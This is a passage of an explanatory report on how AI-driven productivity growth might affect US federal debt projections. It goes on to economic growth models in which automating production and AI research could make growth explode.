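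The budget figures below come from the February baseline and from CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, which summarizes the 30-year extension. Debt here means what the government owes to outside lenders.

| Percent of GDP | 2026 | 2036 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, including interest | 23.3 | 24.4 | 27.9 |
| Revenue | 17.5 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Deficit | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
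| of which interest | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| of which everything else (the primary deficit) | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Debt | 101 | 120 | 175 |

The primary deficit ends a little lower than it starts, so the whole increase in the total deficit comes from interest. These projections can also change quickly. In March 2025, CBO expected debt of 156 percent of GDP in 2055. A year later, after a large tax cut and a rise in interest rates, it expected 172 percent.

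### Pensions to 2100, and projections in Britain and the EU

Social Security's trustees project 75 years ahead, currently to 2100, under three sets of assumptions. In their 2025 report, output per hour grows by 1.63 percent a year in the intermediate set, 1.93 percent in the set most favorable to the program's finances and 1.33 percent in the least favorable. Over 75 years, those rates raise output per hour 3.4-fold, 4.2-fold and 2.7-fold, respectively. An economy growing at 15 percent a year would expand more than 4.2-fold in a little over ten years.

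European governments use similar methods. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility assumed in its 2024 projections that long-run productivity growth would be 1.5 percent a year, which put public debt at 274 percent of GDP in the early 2070s. It also tested rates one percentage point lower and higher. The highest rate, 2.5 percent, was roughly Britain's pace before the 2008 financial crisis, and it kept debt below 100 percent of GDP. The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report, which projects the cost of pensions and care to 2070, assumes that TFP growth settles at 0.8 percent a year, with variants only 0.2 points above and below.

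### The debt rule

One line of arithmetic links growth to debt:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit.

The ratio is debt divided by GDP, and the primary deficit is also a share of GDP. Interest adds to the debt and growth adds to GDP, so old debt shrinks relative to GDP only if the growth rate exceeds the interest rate. The two rates must either both include inflation or both exclude it.

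CBO's projection for 2056 illustrates the rule. Debt is projected to be 172 percent of GDP in 2055. CBO's figures imply an average interest rate of about 4.2 percent and nominal growth of about 3.8 percent, which would raise that debt to just under 173 percent of GDP in 2056. Adding the primary deficit of 2.2 percent of GDP brings the total to 175 percent.

Suppose that debt starts at 101 percent of GDP and the primary deficit stays at 2 percent of GDP. The rates in the following table exclude inflation.

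| Case | Growth | Interest rate | Debt after 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 103 | 123 | 169 |
| Fast growth, interest rate unchanged | 15% | 2.0% | 92 | 43 | 20 |
| Fast growth, interest rate rises as much as growth | 15% | 15.2% | 103 | 123 | 168 |

The first row ends close to CBO's own projection, so the simplification introduces little error. In the second row, fast growth almost eliminates the budget problem. In the third, fast growth makes almost no difference, because the government spends everything it gains from a larger economy on interest.

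The third row leaves out the benefit of having already borrowed at today's rates. The government pays higher rates only when old bonds mature and it has to replace them. If the average rate rose from 2 to 15.2 percent in five equal yearly steps, debt would fall to 80 percent of GDP after four years and then begin rising by about two points a year. In that case, fast growth would cause a large one-time drop in debt but would not end its upward trend.

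Interest rates could plausibly rise with growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and companies that expect high returns want to borrow more. When CBO tests faster productivity growth, it assumes that interest rates rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does, so its method is closer to the third row than the second.

Even without AI, interest rates are a large source of uncertainty. A CBO letter from September 2026, which Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee released with a partisan commentary, estimates that debt would reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056, instead of 175 percent, if rates gradually rose to one percentage point above the baseline. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), the ten-year Treasury rate was 5.2 percent on the day of the release, whereas CBO had assumed an average of 4.1 percent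 for the year.

### How much growth would stop the debt from rising

Published estimates of the growth needed to contain the federal debt range from 3 to 6 percent a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "with 3% growth, we grow our way out of this". CRFB's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) finds that 3.3 percent would hold debt at 100 percent of GDP until 2036. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the figure at 3.5 to 4 percent over a decade. CBO director Phillip Swagel gave the highest estimate at a conference in October 2026, where he thought real growth would need to be 5 to 6 percent, with interest rates of 4 to 5 percent (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

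Swagel warned that he was calculating on the spot, but the debt rule gives a similar result. With debt at 100 percent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2 percent, growth has to exceed the interest rate by about two points to keep the debt ratio steady. At the interest rates he assumed, that means nominal growth of 6 to 7 percent, or 4 to 5 percent after inflation. CRFB's figure is lower partly because faster growth also reduces the deficit in its calculation. It estimates that each extra tenth of a point of growth cuts deficits by $220 billion over ten years and lowers debt in 2036 by 1.6 percent of GDP.

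CRFB also calculates the growth needed for more ambitious goals: 4.4 percent a year to cut the deficit to 3 percent of GDP by 2036, and 7.2 percent to balance the budget. Even 3.3 percent would be hard to sustain with an aging population, because it would require TFP to grow around 2.5 percent a year for a decade. The highest ten-year average since the Second World War was 1.9 percent, from 1959 to 1968.

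Swagel said that CBO has already noticed faster TFP growth, and that its next forecast, due in early 2027, will include its views on AI and show stronger growth. He still doesn't expect the stronger growth to be enough.

### Half a point more growth, and where the savings come from

The most transparent of the 2026 studies is *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf (a former CBO director) and Louise Sheiner. It adds four AI scenarios to CBO's 30-year baseline, using the agency's own estimates of how the budget responds to productivity. Dynan and her coauthors don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, a task they consider "exceedingly difficult". The AI effects in the scenarios are in addition to the 0.1 points already in the baseline.

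In the first scenario, TFP in the nonfarm business sector grows by 1.6 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent, and everyone's income rises in proportion. Since the sector makes up three-quarters of the economy, this directly adds 0.38 percentage points to annual GDP growth. Companies also invest more in response. GDP ends up 5 percent above the baseline after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty, or half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

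An extra half point of growth is a modest boom by historical standards. CBO's baseline growth of 1.7 percent is about 1.6 percent per person, because the population grows slightly. Adding half a point raises the per-person rate to about 2.1 percent, roughly what it would be if AI only kept the old 2 percent trend going.

Debt reaches 136 percent of GDP in 2056, 39 points less than in the baseline. Only two of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Tax receipts rise substantially in dollars, but so does GDP, and the ratio of receipts to GDP changes only because higher incomes push some people into higher tax brackets. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, estimates that one more percentage point of productivity growth would bring in extra revenue equal to 1.8 percent of GDP by 2036. An economy 10 percent larger would yield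 that much extra revenue at today's average tax rate, so the two results are compatible.

Seven points come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 come from spending that doesn't keep up with the economy, for several reasons:

- Social Security links a new retiree's pension to wages, but afterwards raises it only with prices. When wages grow faster, existing retirees fall further behind.
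- CBO's tests hold spending on Medicare, the health program for older people, at its baseline level for the first ten years, however fast the economy grows.
- With higher incomes, fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the health program for the poor.
- Discretionary spending, which was 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025, shrinks to 4.5 percent by 2056. CBO's own test has it falling to 4.0 percent, which Dynan and her coauthors consider unconvincing, so they let it grow with GDP after the first decade.

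The paper gives reasons to doubt that these savings would last. Federal revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and benefits outside Social Security and the big health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP for sixty years, and defense spending has shown none for thirty. As the country grew richer, Congress adjusted taxes and programs so that they roughly kept pace. If it does so again, the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Losing all 30 points would leave debt at about 166 percent of GDP, not far below the baseline.

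This is a serious objection because it concerns what "unchanged policy" means. Leaving the law alone for 30 years of faster growth would produce a smaller government and relatively poorer retirees, which is a substantial change even if Congress never votes on it. The objection doesn't apply equally to every part of the 30 points, because changing the pension formula requires a vote to amend the law, while discretionary spending is decided every year.

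Interest rates matter less here than in the 15 percent example because the extra growth is small. If rates didn't rise, debt would be another 12 percentage points lower, at 124 percent of GDP.

### Who receives the extra income

In the other three scenarios, Dynan and her coauthors vary who gains and how many people lose their jobs.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt in 2056, percent of GDP |
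|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | No extra income | No change | 175 |
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | 136 |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | +16% | 126 |
| 3 | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | The richest fifth | +16% | 126 |
| 4 | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | 126 |

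(Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.)

Greater inequality improves the budget in the second scenario because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The extra revenue outweighs the cost of more people remaining eligible for Medicaid, so debt falls by 49 points instead of 39.

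The third scenario adds job losses that leave about three million people out of work at any one time. Its budget result is less informative, because the authors assume that other workers make up the lost output and don't estimate the extra benefits the unemployed would claim. They reuse the 49-point fall in debt from the previous scenario and say the fall would be smaller if output also fell.

In the fourth scenario, growth increases by twice as much but debt falls by the same 49 points, because all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes more lightly than work. The scenario assumes a 15 percent tax rate on this income. For new investment, it uses 10 percent, a rough average of CBO's estimates of about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings. For existing assets and unusually high profits, it combines the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective 9 percent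 tax on capital gains, which leaves the owner 0.79 × 0.91 of each dollar, a combined rate of 28 percent. Assuming half the income is of each kind gives 19 percent, which is lowered to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

If workers and capital owners in the richest fifth shared the gains, the same growth would cut projected debt by 94 percentage points, leaving it at 81 percent of GDP, lower than today. Whether the income comes as wages or profits therefore affects the debt about as much as whether AI adds half a point or a full point to productivity growth.

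The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, reached a similar conclusion in July. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that an AI productivity boom would have limited benefits for the budget under current tax policies. In the Yale calculations, a shift of income towards capital roughly halves the revenue gain from rapid growth by 2030, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*. It is reassuring that both teams find the same direction of effect, but both rely on current tax rates, which Congress could change.

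### What else an AI boom would cost

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, focus on spending that AI itself might cause, which Dynan and her coauthors mostly leave out. They look only ten years ahead and simulate four kinds of boom: a traditional one that benefits the whole economy, one that disrupts the labor market, one concentrated in health care, and a combination of the three.

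A traditional boom on a scale seen once in a generation would cut the yearly deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036. That is an improvement of $2.2 trillion in that year, and large enough to turn the primary deficit into a surplus. The authors then consider five ways in which AI might differ from earlier booms. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives the sizes of most of them:

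- Better medicine lets people live longer, adding three million people of retirement age by 2036, who draw pensions and use Medicare.
- About six million fewer people work, so they pay less tax and more of them claim benefits.
- Income moves from wages to profits, which lowers the average tax rate.
- Heavy investment in chips and data centers pushes up interest rates and adds about $60 billion to the cost of the debt.
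- An arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade.

Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix the $40 trillion...*, reports that together these effects would cancel between half and two-thirds of the improvement. That would leave $0.7 to $1.1 trillion of the $2.2 trillion. Interest and defense are a small part of the loss, so most of it must come from longer lives, fewer workers and the shift to profits, which are also harder to predict. Longer lives in particular would require AI to reduce mortality within ten years, and better health could also keep some people at work for longer.

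The $60 billion interest figure looks low. It amounts to an extra tenth of a percentage point of interest on the debt that CBO projects for 2036, but in CBO's own tests, interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If AI raised both by a full percentage point, the interest cost would eventually be several times larger.

At least one analyst thinks such costs would outweigh the gains. A commentary in the Washington Examiner describes a model run in which GDP grows around 3 percent and the deficit still grows. Higher productivity raises interest rates, and it makes health care relatively more expensive because wages rise but health services don't become much more efficient. Harris and his coauthors consider the opposite possibility, that AI makes health care more efficient and cheaper. The disagreement matters because health programs account for more of the projected growth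 in noninterest spending than pensions do. Evidence from a few years of AI use in hospitals can't settle it.

Yale's first results, in May, were more hopeful than those in July. The team assumed that labor productivity would grow 2.5 percent a year, the median expectation in a survey of economists. In the best case, with no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). An Axios newsletter (2026) puts the 2035 deficit at 3.7 percent of GDP, compared with 6.2 percent without the productivity boom.

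Fortune (2026) reports that this outcome also requires the government to forgo support for workers whom AI displaces. The think tank Third Way cites smaller effects from the same research center: a deficit 1.6 points lower in favorable productivity scenarios, and 0.8 points lower after accounting for the labor market. The difference between 2.5 and 1.6 points probably reflects different versions or scenarios. In both accounts, helping displaced workers or losing their taxes offsets much of the gain.

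Third Way also describes a more cautious estimate, in which AI raises GDP by about 1.9 percent by 2035 and reduces debt by roughly $435 billion. The 2035 deficit is only 0.3 percentage points of GDP lower. Published estimates of AI's effect on the deficit in the mid-2030s range from almost nothing to nearly five percentage points of GDP, before accounting for the offsetting costs. Harris and his coauthors find that the assumed growth rate matters more than any other variable.

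### Far above the tested range

None of these scenarios comes near explosive growth. In the fourth scenario by Dynan and her coauthors, the economy grows by about 2.7 percent a year. Yale's scenario combines 2.5 percent productivity growth with a workforce that barely expands, which implies economic growth of just under 3 percent. Harris and his coauthors base their boom on historical evidence, so it stays within the range of past American experience. CRFB says 7.2 percent growth would balance the budget, and presents the figure to show how implausible that solution is. Even that rate is less than a quarter of the threshold for explosive growth.

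These estimates hold for small changes around the baseline, but they can't be scaled up to growth of 15 percent. In the first scenario, half a point of extra growth lowers debt by 39 points of GDP. Growth of 15 percent is about 13 points above the baseline, so multiplying would lower debt by more than 1,000 points, and the government would own financial assets worth more than eight times the economy's yearly output.

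The debt rule is bookkeeping and works at any growth rate, but its inputs would no longer be reliable. Under current law, someone who retired at 65 would have the same pension in real terms at 85, while the economy would have grown sixteen-fold. Discretionary spending would fall from about 6 percent of GDP to 1.5 percent if it rose only with inflation for ten years, even though the government would have to compete for staff with vastly richer private employers. Dynan and her coauthors doubt that Congress would accept even much smaller gaps.

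That example assumes that wages rise with output. If they don't, the revenue estimates become unreliable instead. Individual income taxes bring in 52 percent of federal revenue and corporate taxes around 6 percent, and payroll taxes on wages finance most of Social Security. In the fourth scenario, the shares of income going to labor and capital nearly swap after 30 years of growth below 3 percent. With machines doing most of the work, average tax rates from 2022 would be a poor guide to revenue.

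Interest rates would be the largest unknown. In the example above, debt after 30 years of 15 percent growth is 20 or 168 percent of GDP, depending on interest rates. CBO's rule that rates rise about as much as productivity growth is an approximation for changes of half a percentage point. Nobody has observed what interest rates lenders would demand from the US government in an economy that doubles every five years.

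Like the models behind the climate scenarios, these budget models take technical progress as given, so they can't show how such growth would come about. In the AI scenarios, the economists choose how much faster productivity grows.

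## Growth models in which automation makes growth explode

Growth economists have built models in which faster growth is a result rather than an assumption. In these models, the economy invests output in machines that take over work people used to do, which can make output grow faster still. The machines can replace workers in producing goods and services, or researchers in producing ideas.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked through both in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Davidson used models of this kind in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether explosive growth could happen before 2100. Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), puts the main models into a common notation.

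### Machines that do all the work of production

In the models behind the official projections, capital has diminishing returns because there are too few people to operate the extra machines. If α, the exponent on capital, is 0.3, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23 percent.

If machines can do everything that workers do, each new batch of machines brings its own workforce. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the diminishing returns disappear. What remains is

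growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate.

Suppose people save and invest 40 percent of their income, a dollar's worth of machines produces 90 cents of output a year, and 6 percent of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.30, or 30 percent a year, without any technical progress.

For today's economy, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in a paper discussed below, take investment to be 20 percent of output, capital to be worth 2.5 years of output, and depreciation to be 5 percent a year. With these values, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or growth of 3 percent a year. Full automation therefore removes the limit on growth through accumulation, but the rate of growth then depends on how cheaply machines can do people's jobs.

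To get 90 cents of output per dollar of capital, a machine that does one worker's job must cost about 29 percent of what the average worker produces in a year. This rough calculation uses a standard production function in which capital earns a third of income, and it starts from today's ratio of capital to output. If the average worker produces $150,000 a year, the machine must cost about $43,000. At $100,000 per machine, growth would be 14 percent a year, still assuming that people save 40 percent of their income.

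The saving rate matters as much. If people saved only 20 percent, growth in the original example would be 12 percent. But machines that produce 90 cents a year per dollar invested would earn their owners 84 percent a year after depreciation, which is a strong reason to save. Trammell and Korinek note that saving could rise or fall as returns go up, and that automation would also shift income towards capital owners, who tend to save more than people living on wages.

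If technology keeps improving, each machine produces more every year and the growth rate rises. With progress of 1 percent a year, growth in the example would start at 31 percent and reach 44 percent after 30 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. A Type II explosion is a singularity, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date, as in Roodman's curve.

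If a machine that can do any job exists at some price, and wages keep rising while that price doesn't, employers will eventually find it worth buying, even without a sudden breakthrough in robotics. Trammell and Korinek conclude that an economy using such machines will probably arrive at some point, although the argument doesn't establish when. Labor's share of income then falls towards zero. Wages themselves may rise or fall, because people could become more valuable in the work that machines do less well, or they could lose equipment to machines that use it better.

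In an intermediate case, machines can build other machines but can't provide the services people want to consume. In one version, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital, so if α is 0.3, capital growth of 30 percent would produce consumption growth of 9 percent. Labor would keep its share of income in the consumer sector. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on a very particular production function. If people are any harder to replace in consumer services than that function assumes, those services limit consumption growth.

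### Energy and materials

An economy of self-copying machines still needs land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek include these as a fixed resource that earns a constant share of income. Growth no longer accelerates for a given rate of technical progress, and in the long run it settles at

growth rate = rate of technical progress / resource share of income.

Natural resources currently earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share were 5 percent and they were the only scarce input, technical progress of 1 percent a year would produce annual growth of 20 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent when labor is scarce as well. Growth would be 22 percent with the productivity growth in CBO's baseline, and 13 percent with the rate implied by the OECD's scenarios. Scarce resources therefore make growth very fast but steady rather than explosive, and it stays below the 30 percent threshold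 unless technical progress also speeds up.

This holds only while the resource share stays low. If machines can't substitute for energy, its price rises as everything else becomes abundant, and the energy supply eventually limits output. The physical limit is far above current use, since sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. If energy use rose in step with output, it would grow 5,000-fold in about 33 years at 30 percent annual growth, or about 89 years at 10 percent.

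Energy could become a constraint sooner, because it is hard to replace in the short run, though easier over longer periods. An economy that doubles every two or three years has little time to adjust. Trammell and Korinek consider rare metals less of a problem, because these metals exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust and extracting them mainly takes energy.

### What happens if some tasks still need people

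The models so far assume that machines can do every job. Aghion and colleagues give the standard reason for doubting that partial automation would raise growth nearly as much. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors that improve quickly, such as farming, become a smaller part of the economy, while spending shifts to sectors that improve slowly. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

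Economists measure the strength of this effect by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is one or higher, unlimited amounts of one task are enough for unlimited output. If it is below one, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit output.

When the elasticity is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts produced in all tasks, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. If people do one unit of every task, output is 1. If machines then do half of the tasks for free and in unlimited quantities, the reciprocals for those tasks become zero, the average falls from 1 to ½, and output doubles. The workers who used to do those tasks can move to the remaining half, which doubles the amount produced in each and doubles output again, to 4.

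If machines take over nine tenths of tasks, the first step raises output tenfold and the second raises it tenfold again. In general, output can rise by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − b)², where b is the automated share of tasks. The table also gives the limits for an elasticity of 0.3.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay idle | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay idle | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
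|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

These limits apply to the level of output, which can still grow fast as it approaches them. A fourfold increase over 20 years is growth of 7 percent a year, and a hundredfold increase is 26 percent. As long as some fixed set of tasks needs people, bottlenecks prevent endless explosive growth, but growth could still be far above any official projection for two decades.

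The rule also explains how two centuries of automation could have produced steady growth. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks raises the limit on output by 2 percent a year, provided there are enough machines, which matches the long-run American trend. Growth depends on how fast the economy automates the remaining tasks, so 30 percent growth would require automating about 12 percent of them each year. After ten years at that rate, people would still be doing 27 percent of the original tasks.

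In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find from American data that most productivity growth came from moving tasks to machines that were improving by at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. They estimate that productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if no more tasks had been automated after 1950.

Their preferred elasticity is 0.3, which makes bottlenecks severe. They calculate that if AI did all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, free and in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by only 18 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by 50 percent. Both figures assume that the displaced workers stay idle, so they understate the gain if accountants and programmers can find other useful work.

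Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in two ways. If machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business, growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at constant growth. Whether the last few tasks can eventually be automated makes almost no difference before then. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry and every task can be automated, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

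The difference between those futures comes largely from how fast machines improve relative to people. To estimate this, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks had been automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The finding that bottlenecks slow an explosion holds for any elasticity below one, but the dates are much less certain.

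### Machines that do research

In the second mechanism, machines produce ideas. Let A be the level of technology, set to 1 at the start, and write

growth rate of technology = g0 × A^e,

where g0 is the initial growth rate and e measures the feedback. This is Roodman's equation with technology in place of world output, so any positive e leads to a singularity, here after 1 / (e × g0) years. If e is negative, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort increases, and progress slows.

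Roodman got his exponent by fitting a curve to history, whereas e comes from assumptions about how research works.

If e is 0.5 and technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, roughly the normal rate, the singularity comes after 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years, and growth stays below 30 percent until year 193. If AI instead makes research ten times as productive from the start, technology initially grows by 10 percent a year, the singularity comes after 20 years, and growth passes 30 percent after 13. The feedback is equally strong in both cases, so an explosion within the lifetime of people alive today also requires a large initial boost.

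The value of e depends on two numbers, λ and β. Suppose that doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, λ is below one. Suppose also that doubling the level of technology makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β. When only research is automated, doubling technology doubles output, which pays for twice as many research machines. The rate of progress then changes by a factor of 2^λ / 2^β, so e equals λ − β. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

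For the American economy as a whole, the usual estimate of λ/β is about one third, based on the work described earlier on ideas becoming harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 3, e is −2, and every doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to a quarter. In that case, automating only research wouldn't make growth explode, but it would raise long-run productivity growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

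Even so, growth could be very fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. After another five years at the same pace, it could run about 640 million. A temporary burst of research on that scale might be enough to invent the machines that automate production, after which the first mechanism would take over.

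If machines take over production too, the condition becomes much easier to meet. Each gain in technology raises output, which buys more capital, which raises output again. In a model where people and machines share the tasks in fixed proportions of income, growth explodes if

λ / (1 − α) > β,

where α is capital's share of income. When λ/β is one third, capital has to earn more than two thirds of income. Trammell and Korinek also report a higher estimate of λ/β, three fifths, which corrects for the tendency of a growing profession to recruit less able researchers. AI avoids that problem because a company can run copies of its best model. With three fifths, capital's share needs to exceed only 40 percent, and Jones and Tonetti put it at 42 percent for American private business in 2023.

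That doesn't mean the United States is close to a singularity, because the formula requires fully automated research, which doesn't exist yet, and an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between tasks. But it illustrates a surprising earlier result from Aghion and colleagues that, at that elasticity, automating half of production and half of research can be enough for a singularity if ideas raise output strongly enough. With an elasticity below one, their model produces a singularity only if every task is automated.

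The main cases from the review differ in how much they depend on estimates like these:

| What machines can do | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| All production, with technology improving at a steady rate | The growth rate keeps rising | Follows from the model, but the speed depends on the cost of machines |
| All production, with resources earning 5 percent of income | Steady growth at 20 times the rate of technical progress | Whether resources stay a small part of income |
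| All research, but not production | A singularity, faster growth or a slowdown | Whether λ exceeds β |
| All production and all research | A singularity, even with the resource constraint | λ/β only has to exceed one twentieth |

The last row gives the strongest theoretical case for explosive growth, because even the low estimate of λ/β is more than six times the required level. Theory can't determine whether or when machines will be able to do everything.

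In some growth theories, even fully automated research produces less growth. If companies pay for research in the hope of a temporary monopoly, a rapid flow of new ideas shortens each monopoly and makes investment less attractive. Aghion and colleagues describe a version in which partly automating research slows growth. This objection is about incentives, so it is weaker where a government pays for research or a company uses its own discoveries before rivals can replace them.

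Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a roughly 80 percent chance that AI capable of raising world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year would be developed by 2100. Davidson wrote his report to find out whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss forecasts of such powerful AI, and he found none. Besides his idea-based account of past acceleration, he pointed out that growth tends to explode in standard models when machines replace labor. He added that someone who trusts neither argument should still hesitate to rule out another change in growth. But he also considered stagnation highly plausible, which semi-endogenous theory implies when population growth slows.

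*The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a literature review, reports that he put the chance of human-level AI arriving in time for explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30 percent. The review also mentions a figure of over a third, which it implausibly describes as a share of the growth. If that figure is instead the chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth, multiplying the two gives a chance of explosive growth by 2100 of a little over 10 percent.

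### AI research as a network of feedback loops

Averages for the whole economy may be misleading, because AI depends most on two fields where research has been unusually productive. Chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the number of semiconductor researchers grew only a fifth as fast, which implies a λ/β of about 5. In AI software, the computation needed for a given ability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than this efficiency, so λ/β is also above one. Trammell and Korinek warn that these figures leave out whatever each field gained from discoveries elsewhere.

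*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects such fields in a single model, called an innovation network. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips let AI companies run more AI researchers, who write better software and may help design the next chips. Alongside this technological feedback loop is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

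A simplified version shows why the network matters. In it, software and chip research both use AI researchers, whose number grows with software efficiency and chip efficiency. Each field contributes the automated share of its research multiplied by its λ/β, and growth explodes if the two contributions add up to more than one.

Suppose software research is fully automated but its λ/β is only 0.8, so software can't sustain an explosion alone. Chip research is 5 percent automated and has a λ/β of 5, so it contributes 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05, just enough for an explosion. If spillovers from other fields explain much of the past progress in chips and the true λ/β for chips is 2, they contribute only 0.1, and the total of 0.9 is too low. In either case, spending some of the extra output on more chips would add to the total.

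Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The condition for superexponential growth is a theoretical result, while the six-year figure is an estimate that depends on how long past trends in AI continue and how much each field contributes to the others.

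The singularity arrives in about six years here, rather than the 200 in the earlier example, mostly because growth starts faster. Software efficiency that doubles every year has an initial growth rate of about 69 percent in the equation above. At that rate, the singularity is less than six years away if e is 0.25 and 29 years away if e is 0.05, so a small error in measuring the feedback moves the date by decades.

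Forethought's earlier essay on the same loops, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. It estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The physical loops are more likely to sustain acceleration, but would presumably take longer to start because they involve factories.

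Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a model called GATE in 2025. It combines AI development, automation and the wider economy, much like the integrated assessment models used in climate research. According to Trammell and Korinek, GATE and the *AI 2027* scenario both suggest that research could be almost fully automated within several years, followed by rapid economic growth. They add that both rely on "some speculative elements".

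Economic data show no sign of a growth explosion yet. Trammell and Korinek cite tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for changes that should precede one, such as rising growth and a soaring share of investment in information technology. He didn't find them, and an update to 2025 reached the same conclusion. This is decent evidence that automation is not already gradually taking over production. It is much weaker evidence against an explosion that starts inside AI laboratories, because the models predict little effect on GDP until research is almost fully automated.

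### Research that more researchers can't speed up

The feedback loops depend on the assumption that more AI researchers mean faster progress. AI companies already report that their systems speed up internal research, but recent papers emphasize what could break the loop. One of them, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), lists a continuing need for people, computing power or data, but notes that economic growth could ease shortages of computing power and data by paying for more.

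Another difficulty is that the simplest models treat researchers as interchangeable. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore distinguishes between efficiency, which determines how much AI research labor the same chips provide, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Running more copies of a model adds research labor but doesn't necessarily expand the range of tasks AI can do.

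The bottleneck calculation also applies within research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who coauthored the 2017 paper, models a laboratory with a fixed budget. If machines account for 40 percent of its spending, making them 10 percent more productive speeds up progress by about 4 percent. As machines improve, they take up less of the budget, so further improvements help less. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI that did half of all research tasks for free would make research at most four times as fast as when people did everything.

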